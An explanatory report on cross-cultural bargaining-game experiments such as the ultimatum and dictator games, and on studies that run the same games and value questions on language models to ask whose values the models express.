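# Cross-cultural field experiments as tests of whose values language models hold

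## What does it mean to ask whose values a language model holds?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. People now consult chatbots built on these models about careers, marriages and quarrels with their parents. The chatbots' advice often takes a side on matters where societies differ, such as how much a daughter owes her family or what counts as a fair share. Since the 1990s, anthropologists, economists and psychologists have run cross-cultural field experiments, in which they take bargaining games and moral stories to villages and cities around the world, have people play the games for real money, and compare the results. Researchers now give language models the same games and stories to learn which people, if any, the models resemble.

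In this report, a model holds a value if what it says and does follows a regular pattern, such as consistently splitting money evenly or advising people to put their own wishes before their parents'. This definition does not cover whether the model feels or believes anything, which no one has measured. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) use a similar definition in *Value Drifts*. They ask a model many questions about one topic, such as immigration, and have a second model estimate how likely each answer is to support, oppose or stay neutral on it. They treat the average of each probability across the answers as the first model's value on the topic.

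### The WEIRD critique

The worry about whose values a model holds grew out of an older worry about psychology. In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) argued that the behavioural sciences had treated one small group as representative of humanity. They called this group WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). They cited a survey of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, which found that about 68 per cent of subjects came from the United States and 96 per cent from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12 per cent of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates.

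A narrow sample does little harm if people are much the same everywhere, or if the sampled group is near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues found cases where neither was true. One case, from basic visual perception, is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no detectable illusion. The Americans showed the strongest illusion of all the groups tested.

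Researchers use the ultimatum game to study fairness. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Students in industrialised countries usually offered 40 to 50 per cent and often rejected offers below 30 per cent. Many researchers took this pattern to be true of people everywhere until *Economic man in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reported much more variation across fifteen small-scale societies.

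A thought experiment in the 2010 paper by Henrich and colleagues illustrates how a skewed sample can affect theory. Three theorists had built an evolutionary model of the ultimatum game, and it matched the students' behaviour only after they added reputation, so that players knew how their partners had acted before. They concluded that the game shows an evolved human capacity for fairness and punishment. Henrich and colleagues imagined that the theorists had instead been Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, and that all their data came from Tsimane villages. The model without reputation would have fitted those data well, and nobody would have looked for anything more. Henrich and colleagues judged the Tsimane to be about as representative of humanity as Americans are, but at the opposite end of the range.

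Later retellings tend to omit the limits of this critique. "The Weirdest People in the World?" says that people everywhere probably share a great deal, takes no position on whether the differences are cultural in origin, and calls WEIRD people "frequent outliers", which does not mean they always are.

### Like which humans?

Calling a language model "human-like" similarly doesn't specify which humans it resembles. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) uses the term "average human fallacy" for the assumption that a model behaves like the average person and can therefore stand in for one. Moral reasoning and personality vary across cultures, so the average depends on who is counted. Even if the training text represented everyone, the developers' later adjustments would move the model away from that text's average.

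*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, thousands of multiple-choice dilemmas drawn from Reddit posts. Each option stood for a different value, such as security, achievement or tradition. The models' average pattern of choices correlated at 0.99 with the human average, where 1 is a perfect match. But the 47 human participants were all born and living in the United States, a restriction the researchers chose to exclude cultural differences. The figure therefore measures how closely the models match the average of a small group of Americans. Few of the participants may have been close to that average themselves, since correlations between pairs of them ranged from −0.79 to 0.98, while every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or more on the dilemmas.

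### How training could carry one population's values

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of an enormous body of text, and the training process corrects its internal numbers after every error. To predict well what people write about weddings, debts or insults, the model must learn patterns in how those people think about them, so what it learns depends on who wrote the text.

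Much of the training text comes from the web. Common Crawl, an organisation whose archive of web pages feeds many training sets, started a project in December 2024 to correct the overrepresentation of English in its data. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) reports that 49.5 per cent of websites used English in August 2026, compared with 6.0 per cent for Spanish and 5.9 per cent for German. These figures are shares of sites, and developers may filter or reweight the pages, but the raw material is heavily weighted towards English. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) adds that many people elsewhere in the world are illiterate or offline, and that AI companies find it harder to collect what the others publish. Any account in the training text of what a Tsimane farmer considers a fair offer was probably written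 by an anthropologist.

The second stage is post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. It commonly has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, raters mark the better answer in each pair, and the model shifts towards the kind they chose. Bias at this stage can come from the people or other models that wrote the examples and rated the answers, a much smaller source than the web.

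The values a model expresses depend partly on the examples used to fine-tune it. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same small Llama 3 model on two popular datasets and tracked its answers about immigration. With a dataset of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. With a dataset of synthetic instructions, that probability barely changed, but the probability of an answer supporting immigration rose by 0.15. Preference optimisation afterwards usually changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express similar values.

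A slight majority in the examples can also grow into a large one in the model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They trained three open models of about 8 billion parameters on mixtures running from 0 to 100 per cent of one group's answers, and then computed an agreement score:

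agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model sided with the first and the second group. A model that mirrored a 70 per cent mixture would score 0.7. On questions whose content the training had covered, the models overshot: their scores lay further from an even 0.5 than the mixture did. The effect mostly went away when the models reasoned before answering, though they still leaned towards the larger group. All the groups were American, divided by party, education or religion, so it is an inference (a reasonable one) that whole societies would fare the same way.

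*The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a model to label public training data for cultural content, from festivals and food to local manners. It found such content in 65 per cent of a pretraining sample, 12 per cent of a fine-tuning set, 18 per cent of a preference set and under 1 per cent of a set for teaching reasoning. Human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural, so the shares are rough, but the drop after pretraining is too large to be an artefact of labelling. The later training data therefore contains few examples of the ways of any particular society, though this scarcity does not make it Western.

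Post-training also does not erase what a model learned in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score another model's answers during post-training in place of human raters. One developer had built two of them with the same preference data, one on Google's Gemma and one on Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version rated variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama version rated variants of "Freedom" highest. The researchers traced the difference to the pretrained models. Google and Meta are both American, so a model's values need not match its maker's nationality. The language of the training text does not determine a model's values either. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) reports that a model post-trained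 on Arabic did not move towards Arab values on a standard survey, though this may reflect the survey as much as the model.

### Three questions in one

The question "Whose values does a language model hold?" combines three questions that need separate tests. The first is what the model does by default, when nobody has named a persona, country or culture. The second is whether its behavior changes with the language of the prompt. The third is whether it can imitate a named society when told to.

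An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Suppose that people in country A, playing for money, give a stranger 48 coins out of 100 on average, and people in country B give 30. A researcher asks a model to divide 100 coins with a stranger, without mentioning a country. It gives 50 whether she asks in A's language or B's. When she tells it, in A's language, to act as a person from B would, it gives 10. By default this model resembles A, and the language makes no difference. Its imitation of B moves in the right direction but goes much too far. A second model gives 50, 38 and 31 in the same three tests, so it also resembles A when asked in A's language, but it moves toward B when asked in B's language and imitates B closely when told to.

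A researcher who made only the first request would report that the two models hold the same values, and one who made only the last would credit the second model with B's values, though it has only shown that it knows them. Which test matters depends on the use. When a person types in Hindi and says nothing about herself, the answers she gets depend on the model's default and the effect of language. A company that wants simulated survey respondents needs good imitation and may not care about the rest.

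Some studies do keep the questions separate. Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, tested six models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5, in English and Chinese. In each language, they prompted the models with no country named, with an American identity, and with a Chinese identity. But to make sure the models replied, they changed "do you feel" to "does the average person feel", so even the condition with no country named, meant as the default, asked the model about other people.

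Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked models for advice on ten personal dilemmas and varied the language separately from a sentence such as "I am from India". This sentence gives the model information about the user without asking it to play a role, so it tests adaptation, which is closely related to imitation. With the country held fixed, switching from English to the local language moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice slightly towards family and group, moved Gemini 2.5 Flash's slightly towards the individual, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's. A study that changed language and country together would have missed these separate effects of language.

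### Stated values and shown values

One can find out what someone values by asking, as surveys do, or by watching what the person chooses when the choice requires giving something up. Economists call the results stated and revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to models, comparing the principles a model gives in reply to general questions with the decisions it makes in concrete situations.

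What people say they value often differs from what they choose. A standard survey question asks whether most people can be trusted. Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Trust*, compared the answers with behaviour in a game where one player sends money to another, the experimenter increases it, and the second player decides how much to send back. The answers predicted whether people were trustworthy much better than whether they trusted others. Aksoy, Harwell and colleagues (2018) reproduced this result, then gave both players money at the start, as in the original version of the game. With that change, the survey answers correlated with behaviour. Choices are better evidence than declarations in some respects, but they depend on the rules of the game.

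Field experimenters wanted choices with real stakes because surveys and observation each have a weakness. Survey respondents lose nothing by giving whatever answer sounds decent, and researchers don't know whether a respondent took "people" to mean his cousins or strangers in the capital. An anthropologist who lives in a village for years sees plenty of sharing but cannot easily tell generosity from fear of gossip. An anonymous offer of real money to a stranger comes closer to separating the two. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues noted in 2005 that fairness did not vanish in experiments with high stakes, although sceptics had suspected it would.

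A model that divides 100 coins gives up nothing, so half of this rationale doesn't apply to it. The other half, the contrast between general questions and particular decisions, still matters. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, report that models often give neutral or safety-trained replies to survey-style questions, so they recast the questions as dilemmas. Huang and colleagues compared answers to a values questionnaire with choices in dilemmas and found correlations of only 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

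Any method of measuring values can lack reliability or construct validity. Reliability means that a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it or trivially rewords it. In Huang and colleagues' study, people who faced the same dilemma twice made the same choice only 69 per cent of the time. The models' questionnaire scores varied by 9.3 per cent with wording, while their choices in dilemmas varied by 2.5 per cent. Construct validity means that a test measures what its users say it measures. A trust question that picks out trustworthy people instead of trusting ones lacks construct validity, even if the answers are consistent.

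Measurement invariance means a test works the same way in two groups, so researchers can compare their scores. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, a reply to the WEIRD paper, doubted that economic games meet this condition even among humans. They agreed that psychology's samples were too narrow, but suggested that players in different places may interpret the situation differently. If one player sees the money as a windfall to share and another sees it as wages, they may make different offers even if they share the same idea of fairness. There is more reason for doubt when one group is a language model, which has no use for the money and may have read about the game.

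## How did field experiments measure fairness across societies?

Most of the evidence on how fairness varies across societies comes from two games. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a pot of, say, 10 coins, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The responder knows the size of the pot, and the two play only once and never learn each other's identity. In the dictator game, the first player also decides how much to give, but the second player cannot refuse.

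University students usually offer nearly half as proposers and often reject low offers as responders. If both players cared only about money, and each knew this about the other, the proposer would offer a single coin and the responder would accept it, because one coin is better than none. Students are less generous as dictators. Henrich and colleagues, in their 2005 article on fifteen small-scale societies, report that the students' average gift is 20 to 30 per cent and their most common gift is nothing.

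### Fairness or prudence?

An offer of half looks fair, but the proposer may simply fear a rejection. To separate the two motives, one needs to know what responders in that place will accept. The proposer's expected earnings are

expected earnings = (pot − offer) × chance that the responder accepts

Suppose responders in a village are offered a share of 10 coins. They accept 2 coins half the time, 3 coins 80% of the time, and 5 coins every time.

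| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps, if accepted | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 8 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 80% | 7 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5.0 |

Of these three offers, 3 earns the proposer the most on average, so economists call it the income-maximising offer. A villager who offers 3 may be as selfish as the people in textbook models, while one who offers 5 gives up 0.6 coins on average. In a second village, where people accept anything, the income-maximising offer is 1 coin. A proposer who offers 3 there gives away two coins she could have kept, so the same offer can be generous rather than prudent.

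The dictator game gives a second check because the recipient can't reject the offer. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2004), in *Overview and Synthesis*, recommend using both games for this reason. If people offer 4 coins in the ultimatum game and 3 in the dictator game, they offered roughly one of the four coins to avoid rejection.

### From the Machiguenga to fifteen societies

By the mid-1990s, students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem, Tokyo and Yogyakarta had played the ultimatum game in much the same way. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried it with the Machiguenga, slash-and-burn farmers in the Peruvian Amazon. Across 21 pairs, the average offer was 26 per cent of the money and the most common was 15 per cent. More than three quarters of the offers were below 30 per cent, yet responders rejected only one. When Henrich ran the same protocol with graduate students at the University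 of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the average offer was 48 per cent.

The unusual result among the Machiguenga might have come from unusual circumstances. In November 1997 a research network of the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, brought a dozen field researchers and several economists together for three days to redesign the games for people who could not read and lived far from any laboratory. They picked some societies that resembled the Machiguenga, to see whether the result would repeat, and others that differed from one another as much as possible. The researchers then returned to places where they already worked, and met again two years later to compare their findings. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reported the first results. A book followed in 2004, and the 2005 article was published with commentaries from critics and a reply.

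In all, 564 pairs played the ultimatum game, in fifteen societies of foragers, herders and small farmers spread over twelve countries. Average offers ran from about a quarter of the pot to 58 per cent. A selection from Henrich and colleagues' 2005 article shows how differently people also responded to the offers:

| Society | Livelihood | Pairs | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
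| Lamalera (Indonesia) | Whale hunting and trade | 19 | 58% | 4 of 20 (invented by the researcher) |
| Aché (Paraguay) | Gardening and foraging | 51 | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Orma (Kenya) | Herding | 56 | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | Foraging and gardening | 30 | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | Foraging and gardening | 25 | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | Gardening and foraging | 70 | 37% | 0 of 70 |
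| Hadza (Tanzania) | Foraging | 55 | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | Gardening and foraging | 21 | 26% | 1 of 21 |

The Tsimane accepted every offer, although nearly half were at or below 30 per cent of the pot. The Hadza also made low offers, but they rejected 43 per cent of those at or below a fifth of the pot. The Au and the Gnau made offers of more than half, which students almost never do, and responders refused these about as often as low ones. In much of New Guinea, a large unrequested gift puts the receiver in debt to the giver, who can choose when and how to collect. Henrich and colleagues suggest that generous offers from an unknown partner made responders wary of a similar debt.

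To test whether proposers were being fair or only prudent, the researchers estimated the income-maximising offer in each society where responders had rejected enough offers to allow it. Hadza proposers and the farmers among the Sangu, another Tanzanian people, came close to this amount, but most of the others offered clearly more. A dislike of risk could explain the higher offers, since a player may prefer a certain 5 coins to a gamble worth 5.6 on average, but the dislike would have to be implausibly strong. To account for the offers of the Shona, farmers in Zimbabwe, a player would have to value four cents for certain as much as an even chance of keeping nine dollars. The researchers also measured attitudes to risk directly among the Sangu and the Mapuche of Chile, and found that both groups liked gambles.

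Proposers' pessimism about rejection is harder to rule out, because they never see the acceptance rates. In six societies, including the Machiguenga, the average offer was just above the highest income-maximising offer the data could support, as if people had guessed the largest offer anyone might refuse and gone slightly over it. Henrich and colleagues accept that pessimism could explain this gap, so the ultimatum offers from those six societies do not by themselves establish a taste for fairness.

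Better evidence comes from the Orma, the Hadza and the Tsimane, who also played the dictator game. They gave 31, 20 and 32 per cent on average, which is 70, 60 and 86 per cent of what they had offered when the other player could refuse. Most of the money they offered was therefore not meant to avoid rejection. A comparison from the village of Conambo in Ecuador supports the same conclusion. The Achuar and the Quichua live there side by side and often intermarry. The researcher paired players at random across the two groups, so every proposer faced the same real chance of rejection. Achuar proposers offered 43 per cent and Quichua proposers 25. But the two groups may have held different beliefs about that chance, and there were only about fifteen proposers in each.

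### Markets and cooperation

To explain the differences, the team ranked the societies on several features of daily life. One was how much a family's livelihood depends on working with people outside it. Machiguenga and Tsimane families get by almost alone, while Lamalera's whalers go to sea in crews of a dozen or more. Another was market integration, meaning how much people buy, sell and work for wages. To rank the societies, the field researchers stood in a line, each compared the society they knew with those of the people on either side, and they swapped places until nobody needed to move. Henrich and colleagues then averaged the market ranking with rankings of settlement size and political complexity, which were correlated with it.

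In the 2005 analysis by Henrich and colleagues, these two measures accounted for 47 per cent of the variance in the societies' average offers, after a correction for the number of predictors. The fitted equation is

average offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × cooperation score + 0.012 × market score

The equation predicts that the Machiguenga, with scores of 1 and 4.5, would offer about 34 per cent, and they offered 26. It predicts about 52 per cent for Lamalera, with scores of 7 and 9, and people there offered 58. The predictions are in the right order, but each is off by several points. In 2001 Henrich and colleagues had reported a higher share of the variation in offers explained, 68 per cent, using a ranking of market exchange alone instead of the combined index. With so few societies and such rough scores, the direction of the relationship is more trustworthy than either percentage.

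Many readers were surprised that fairness increased with market exchange, because they expected markets to make people selfish. Henrich and colleagues suggest that people who often deal with strangers pick up rules for treating them, but say they cannot tell whether markets produce fair dealing or fair dealing lets markets grow.

But the people who traded most were generally no fairer than their neighbours, which counts against the idea that trading teaches fairness. Wage work had no relation to ultimatum offers in six of the societies, and wage earners clearly offered more only among the Orma. Tsimane villagers near the market town of San Borja played no differently from those in remote villages. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi raised this difficulty in his commentary. Henrich and colleagues replied that people copy the successful members of their group, so contact with markets may shift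 a whole community's habits, including those of people who never trade. This explanation could be right, but the games did not test it.

Age, sex, schooling and wealth did not consistently predict a person's offer. Differences between societies accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variance in individual offers, so most of the variation was among members of the same society. This matters when comparing a language model with a society. A model that offered 37 per cent would match the Tsimane average, but about two thirds of Tsimane proposers offered 50, 30 or 25 per cent.

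### The field protocol

To run laboratory games in villages, the researchers explained the rules aloud, to a group or to one person at a time, and worked through examples. They tested whether each person had understood and turned away those who had not. In 2001 Henrich and colleagues wrote that they had done this in all cases, but the 2005 article says "in most cases". Screening did not remove all confusion. Hadza women who needed fewer practice examples made higher offers, though the women's offers also rose steeply with the size of their camp.

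The stakes were usually worth a day's local wages or more, so turning down an offer cost something. In Lamalera they were worth ten days' wages, and the anthropologist used packets of cigarettes because playing for cash would have looked like gambling. Players did not know who their partners were, but the experimenter knew what everyone had done. At some sites the researchers kept all the players together until the end and forbade them to talk. At others they went from house to house, occasionally over several weeks, which gave people time to discuss the game.

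Nearly everyone who ran a game was an anthropologist who knew the place, having spent between one and 75 months in the field beforehand. They could recognise when a phrase in the instructions had a local meaning, and at most sites they interviewed at least some players afterwards about how they had understood the game.

The sites also differed in ways the team had not planned. The 2001 paper describes the protocols as identical, while the 2005 article lists eight kinds of variation. Only some researchers paid people for turning up. Some told players that the money initially belonged to the proposer, while others said it belonged to the pair. In Paraguay, Kim Hill did not describe the ultimatum game neutrally to the Aché, but compared it to how they share the fat of a hunted animal. In Ecuador, John Patton called people together for a *minga*, the local word for a communal work party.

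In his commentary, the anthropologist Richard Sosis suggested that such differences might account for some of the results. The strongest evidence against this comes from cases where one researcher used the same protocol in several places. In Henrich's ultimatum games, average offers were 26 per cent among the Machiguenga, 34 per cent among the Mapuche and 48 per cent among the students in Los Angeles. Patton's *minga* included both the Achuar and the Quichua, whose offers were 18 percentage points apart.

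### The second phase

The team answered more fully by repeating the experiments with tighter controls. In the second phase, every researcher used the same script, kept players together, paid them for coming and used only money as stakes. The team also checked each translation by back-translation, in which a second person who has not seen the original translates the text back for comparison. Early results, reported in Henrich and colleagues' 2005 reply, were much like those of the first round, with average ultimatum offers from 25 to 51 per cent. The Hadza and the Tsimane played much as they had before, although the procedures used with them had changed more than most.

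Henrich and his co-workers published the full study in 2010 as *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*. It covered fifteen populations and three games: the dictator game, the ultimatum game, and one in which an onlooker could pay to punish an unfair division. The team measured market integration by the share of calories people bought, instead of having researchers rank the populations. Populations that bought more of their food made fairer offers. People who belonged to a world religion, such as Islam or Christianity, also made fairer offers, though not on every measure, and larger communities punished more.

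Measuring calories improves on the researchers' own rankings, so a relationship that holds under both measures deserves more confidence. The evidence is still correlational, because nobody can assign villages to markets at random, as Burnham and Kurzban pointed out in a commentary on the first phase.

### What does a player think the game is?

The Orma of Kenya played a public goods game as well as the other two games. In it, players pay into a common pot that the experimenter enlarges and shares out equally. The anthropologist Jean Ensminger's assistants recognised it at once as *harambee*, the village collection for a school or a road, and the players gave 58 per cent of their money on average. Richer households are expected to give more in a real *harambee*, and richer players gave more in the game. Wealth had no such effect on offers in the ultimatum game, which the Orma had not connected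 with *harambee*. They thus seem to have applied a specific local rule to one game but not the other. Only 24 men played, but the pattern is hard to explain by a general trait of generosity.

Christophe Heintz, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argued in his commentary that every player has to interpret what the experimenter wants, so a choice may show which rule the situation called to mind but little about how much the player values fairness. Baumard and Sperber later raised similar doubts about economic games, as discussed in the previous section. Framing experiments with students support this view. Todd Davies, another commentator, cited a study in which cooperation rose from one third to two thirds when the experimenters renamed the "Wall Street Game" the "Community Game".

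Henrich and colleagues replied that most participants did not link the games to anything in their lives, even when interviewers asked. They added that framing affects the ultimatum game less than the dictator game, because the threat of rejection constrains offers. Still, they concluded that they could not tell from their data whether behavior in the games came from general dispositions or from rules tied to particular situations. A defender of the games can accept that conclusion. If the Orma see a *harambee* where students see an investment problem, the two groups still differ, though in how they interpret the game rather than in how much they care about strangers.

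### The third person in the room

Gigerenzer and Gigerenzer objected that the ultimatum game has a third player, the experimenter, who supplies the money, gets it back after a rejection and watches everything. A villager may offer half to impress this well-connected visitor, or accept a low offer out of politeness.

Henrich and colleagues gave several reasons to doubt that the experimenter's presence explained the offers. The length of time a researcher had spent at a site did not predict the offers there. Henrich also ran a related cooperation game among the Mapuche with four different experimenters. His own presence made no difference, but players cooperated less with a local man from another ethnic group. In the second phase, four teams ran dictator games in which not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. This changed behaviour only in a small town in Missouri, and only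 slightly. A wish to look good should also raise offers, yet people in most of the small-scale societies offered less than students did.

A related worry is that the players may not have been anonymous to one another. Sullivan and Lyle observed that the highest rejection rates came from the Au, the Gnau and the Hadza, who live in such close quarters that almost nothing stays secret. Someone who expects the village to find out may refuse a gift rather than owe a favour. Henrich and colleagues pointed to public and private versions of the public goods game among the Machiguenga and the Aché, which gave nearly the same results. This suggests that anonymity made little difference among those two peoples, but it does not settle the matter for the three that Sullivan and Lyle named.

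### Small samples

Some samples were small, with only ten pairs each of Kazakhs and Torguud Mongols. Henrich and colleagues defended their sample sizes, saying that the best-known study of students used 27 to 30 pairs per country, while theirs averaged 38 per society, and that giving larger samples more weight barely changed the main results.

This is a fair defence of the average offers but a weaker one of the rejection rates, because responders get few low offers to reject. The Au rejection rate for offers of a fifth or less comes from a single offer. The 2001 paper reports that Quichua responders rejected two of 13 offers, but the 2005 article reports none of 14. Most of the rejection rates are rough, so the average offers are a better basis for comparing a model with a particular society.

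### Game play and daily life

The project's most appealing claim is that people behave in the games the way they do in daily life. In Lamalera, where a designated person divides each whale into set portions, most proposers split the pot evenly and most of the rest gave away more than half. Aché hunters leave their kill outside the camp for others to find and share, and Aché players made generous offers. The Hadza also share meat, but grudgingly and for fear of gossip, and some wait until dark to sneak it home. Hadza players made low offers and often punished low offers from others.

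These parallels are suggestive, but the researchers drew them after seeing the results. Both the Aché and the Hadza share meat widely, so someone who knew only that would have predicted generous offers from both. The Aché case is also partly circular, since Hill had used meat-sharing to explain the game.

Grace and Kemp, two psychologists in New Zealand, argued in their commentary that nobody had yet shown what real-world behavior the ultimatum game predicts. In results from richer countries, they found that responders rejected more offers where the state spent a larger share of national income on health and pensions, with a correlation of 0.51. They could easily explain this by saying that people used to decent treatment refuse poor offers, but they showed that they could have explained the opposite result almost as well.

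A better test would compare how the same people, or at least the same villages, behave inside and outside the game. Tsimane offers varied between villages, but in 2005 Henrich and colleagues did not know whether the villages that offered more also shared more in ordinary life.

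## How do language models play the same bargaining games?

A researcher can run the ultimatum game on a language model in minutes by typing out the rules, telling the model which player it is, and asking for an offer or a decision. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, did this with the GPT models of the time, identifying each simulated player by a title and a surname. The largest model accepted and refused offers in much the same pattern as people in published studies. But Aher and colleagues warned that a model trained on reports of an experiment may simply repeat the results. They wrote new material that the models could not have read for their other three experiments, but not for the ultimatum game.

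### Default play

In later tests, models usually give more than people do in the dictator game and settle for less as responders in the ultimatum game. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, collected 100 answers per role from GPT-4o (the November 2024 version), DeepSeek-V3-0324, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared these with human decisions from MobLab, an online platform for economic games. GPT-4o gave away 50 of its 100 dollars every time it was dictator, and as responder it always named 1 dollar as the least it would accept. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen also gave more than people did as dictators, and all the models except DeepSeek-V3 accepted less than people did as responders. The models' offers in the ultimatum game differed less from people's, and only Qwen clearly offered more.

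Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave the dictator game to eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3 mini. They wrote the instructions in ten neutral wordings and ran each ten times. Most models usually split the money evenly, whereas people in a large review of dictator games gave away about 28 per cent. When a model didn't split it evenly, it usually gave away more than half. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which kept the larger share more often than the others did.

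*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen studies of models and people in strategic games and found the same tendency in bargaining: models make more equal offers than people and reject fewer unfair ones. Teo could not estimate how large the differences are, because the studies measured different things and took their human figures from different sources. Teo's explanation is that people depart from the textbook solution because their ability to calculate is limited, while models have read the solution and reproduce it. This would explain why GPT-4o accepts one dollar, as a textbook responder would, but not why it splits money evenly, since a textbook dictator keeps everything. A player with no use for money could easily do both, as could one trained to be agreeable, and default play alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

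The default also varies between developers and between releases. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the ultimatum game, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent, close to the average of 40 per cent across 37 human studies, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. The models differed much more in the prisoner's dilemma, where two players do best jointly by cooperating but each gains by defecting. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8 to 57 per cent. A finding about GPT-4o may therefore not hold for its successors, and none of these comparisons includes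 the newest models of late 2026.

### How instructions change the split

Companies usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's first message. Einwiller and colleagues found that short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. The long one that DeepSeek used for its own chatbot made DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini markedly more generous, and Grok's had a similar effect on Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini. Claude's system prompt changed little. Gemini also gave away far more when the currency was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin".

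Wang and colleagues found that giving the model a persona defined by age, sex, ethnicity, education or occupation changed its play significantly in 36 per cent of comparisons, and in 52 per cent when it was the responder in the ultimatum game. Replacing an open question with a list of 21 options changed its play more often, in 55 per cent of comparisons.

A single word in the prompt can have a larger effect than all of this. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, measured how much Llama-3.1-8B gave as dictator by averaging the amounts it was most likely to name, weighted by their probabilities. It gave 46.4 per cent with no persona, 49.1 per cent as "a generous decision maker" and 22.1 per cent as "a selfish decision maker". The model is therefore closest to the human average of 28 per cent with the selfish persona. That result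 is also close to the 20 per cent that the Hadza gave in the field, but the similarity does not show that the model has acquired Hadza values.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity under the generous and selfish prompts, and turned the difference into a signal that they could add or subtract while the model answered a prompt with no persona. Adding the signal moved gifts towards half, and subtracting it moved them towards nothing. The same signal raised or lowered the model's offers in the ultimatum game and the smallest offer it would accept. This small model, at least, seems to use some of the same internal machinery across the games, rather than just a separate memorised answer for each.

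### Synthetic cultural agents

*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) is the most direct attempt to repeat the field studies on a model. The researchers presented a revised version in 2026 under a more cautious title, *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*. Both versions tell a model to answer as a member of a named society, a method called cultural prompting. Five of the societies, the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimane, Aché and Orma, had played the ultimatum game in the field. The researchers found no published games for the sixth, the Yanomami of the Amazon.

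To build an agent, a program searched Google for what characterises the people the agent represents and copied the text of the top results. It cut the text into pieces of about 2,000 words and selected the most relevant. A language model then condensed these into a profile of at most a few hundred words, covering topics such as livelihood, kinship, social organisation and values. The main text of the 2026 version names Claude 3 Opus as the preferred model for this step, but the code in the appendix uses GPT-4. The sources listed for the Hadza include Wikipedia, a National Geographic encyclopedia entry, a radio station's report on gut bacteria and an essay calling their way of life "depression-proof".

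The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 the profile and told it to answer as a representative member of the tribe. They chose this older model because it was cheap and fast, and reported that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did no better. The stake was 10 dollars, described as a day's earnings. The agent answered yes or no to each of eleven possible divisions, from nothing to the whole sum in steps of 10 per cent, whereas a villager would choose an offer. The researchers put each question to this one representative agent 100 times, so the answers do not represent 100 different people.

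For each role, González Bonorino and colleagues used a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test to check whether the groups' answers differed when the size of the offer was held constant. The test statistics were 27.5 for dictators, 60.8 for proposers and 27.7 for responders, all with p-values below 0.001. These results indicate that changing the profile changes the answers, but they do not show whether agents given the profiles of more generous societies were also more generous.

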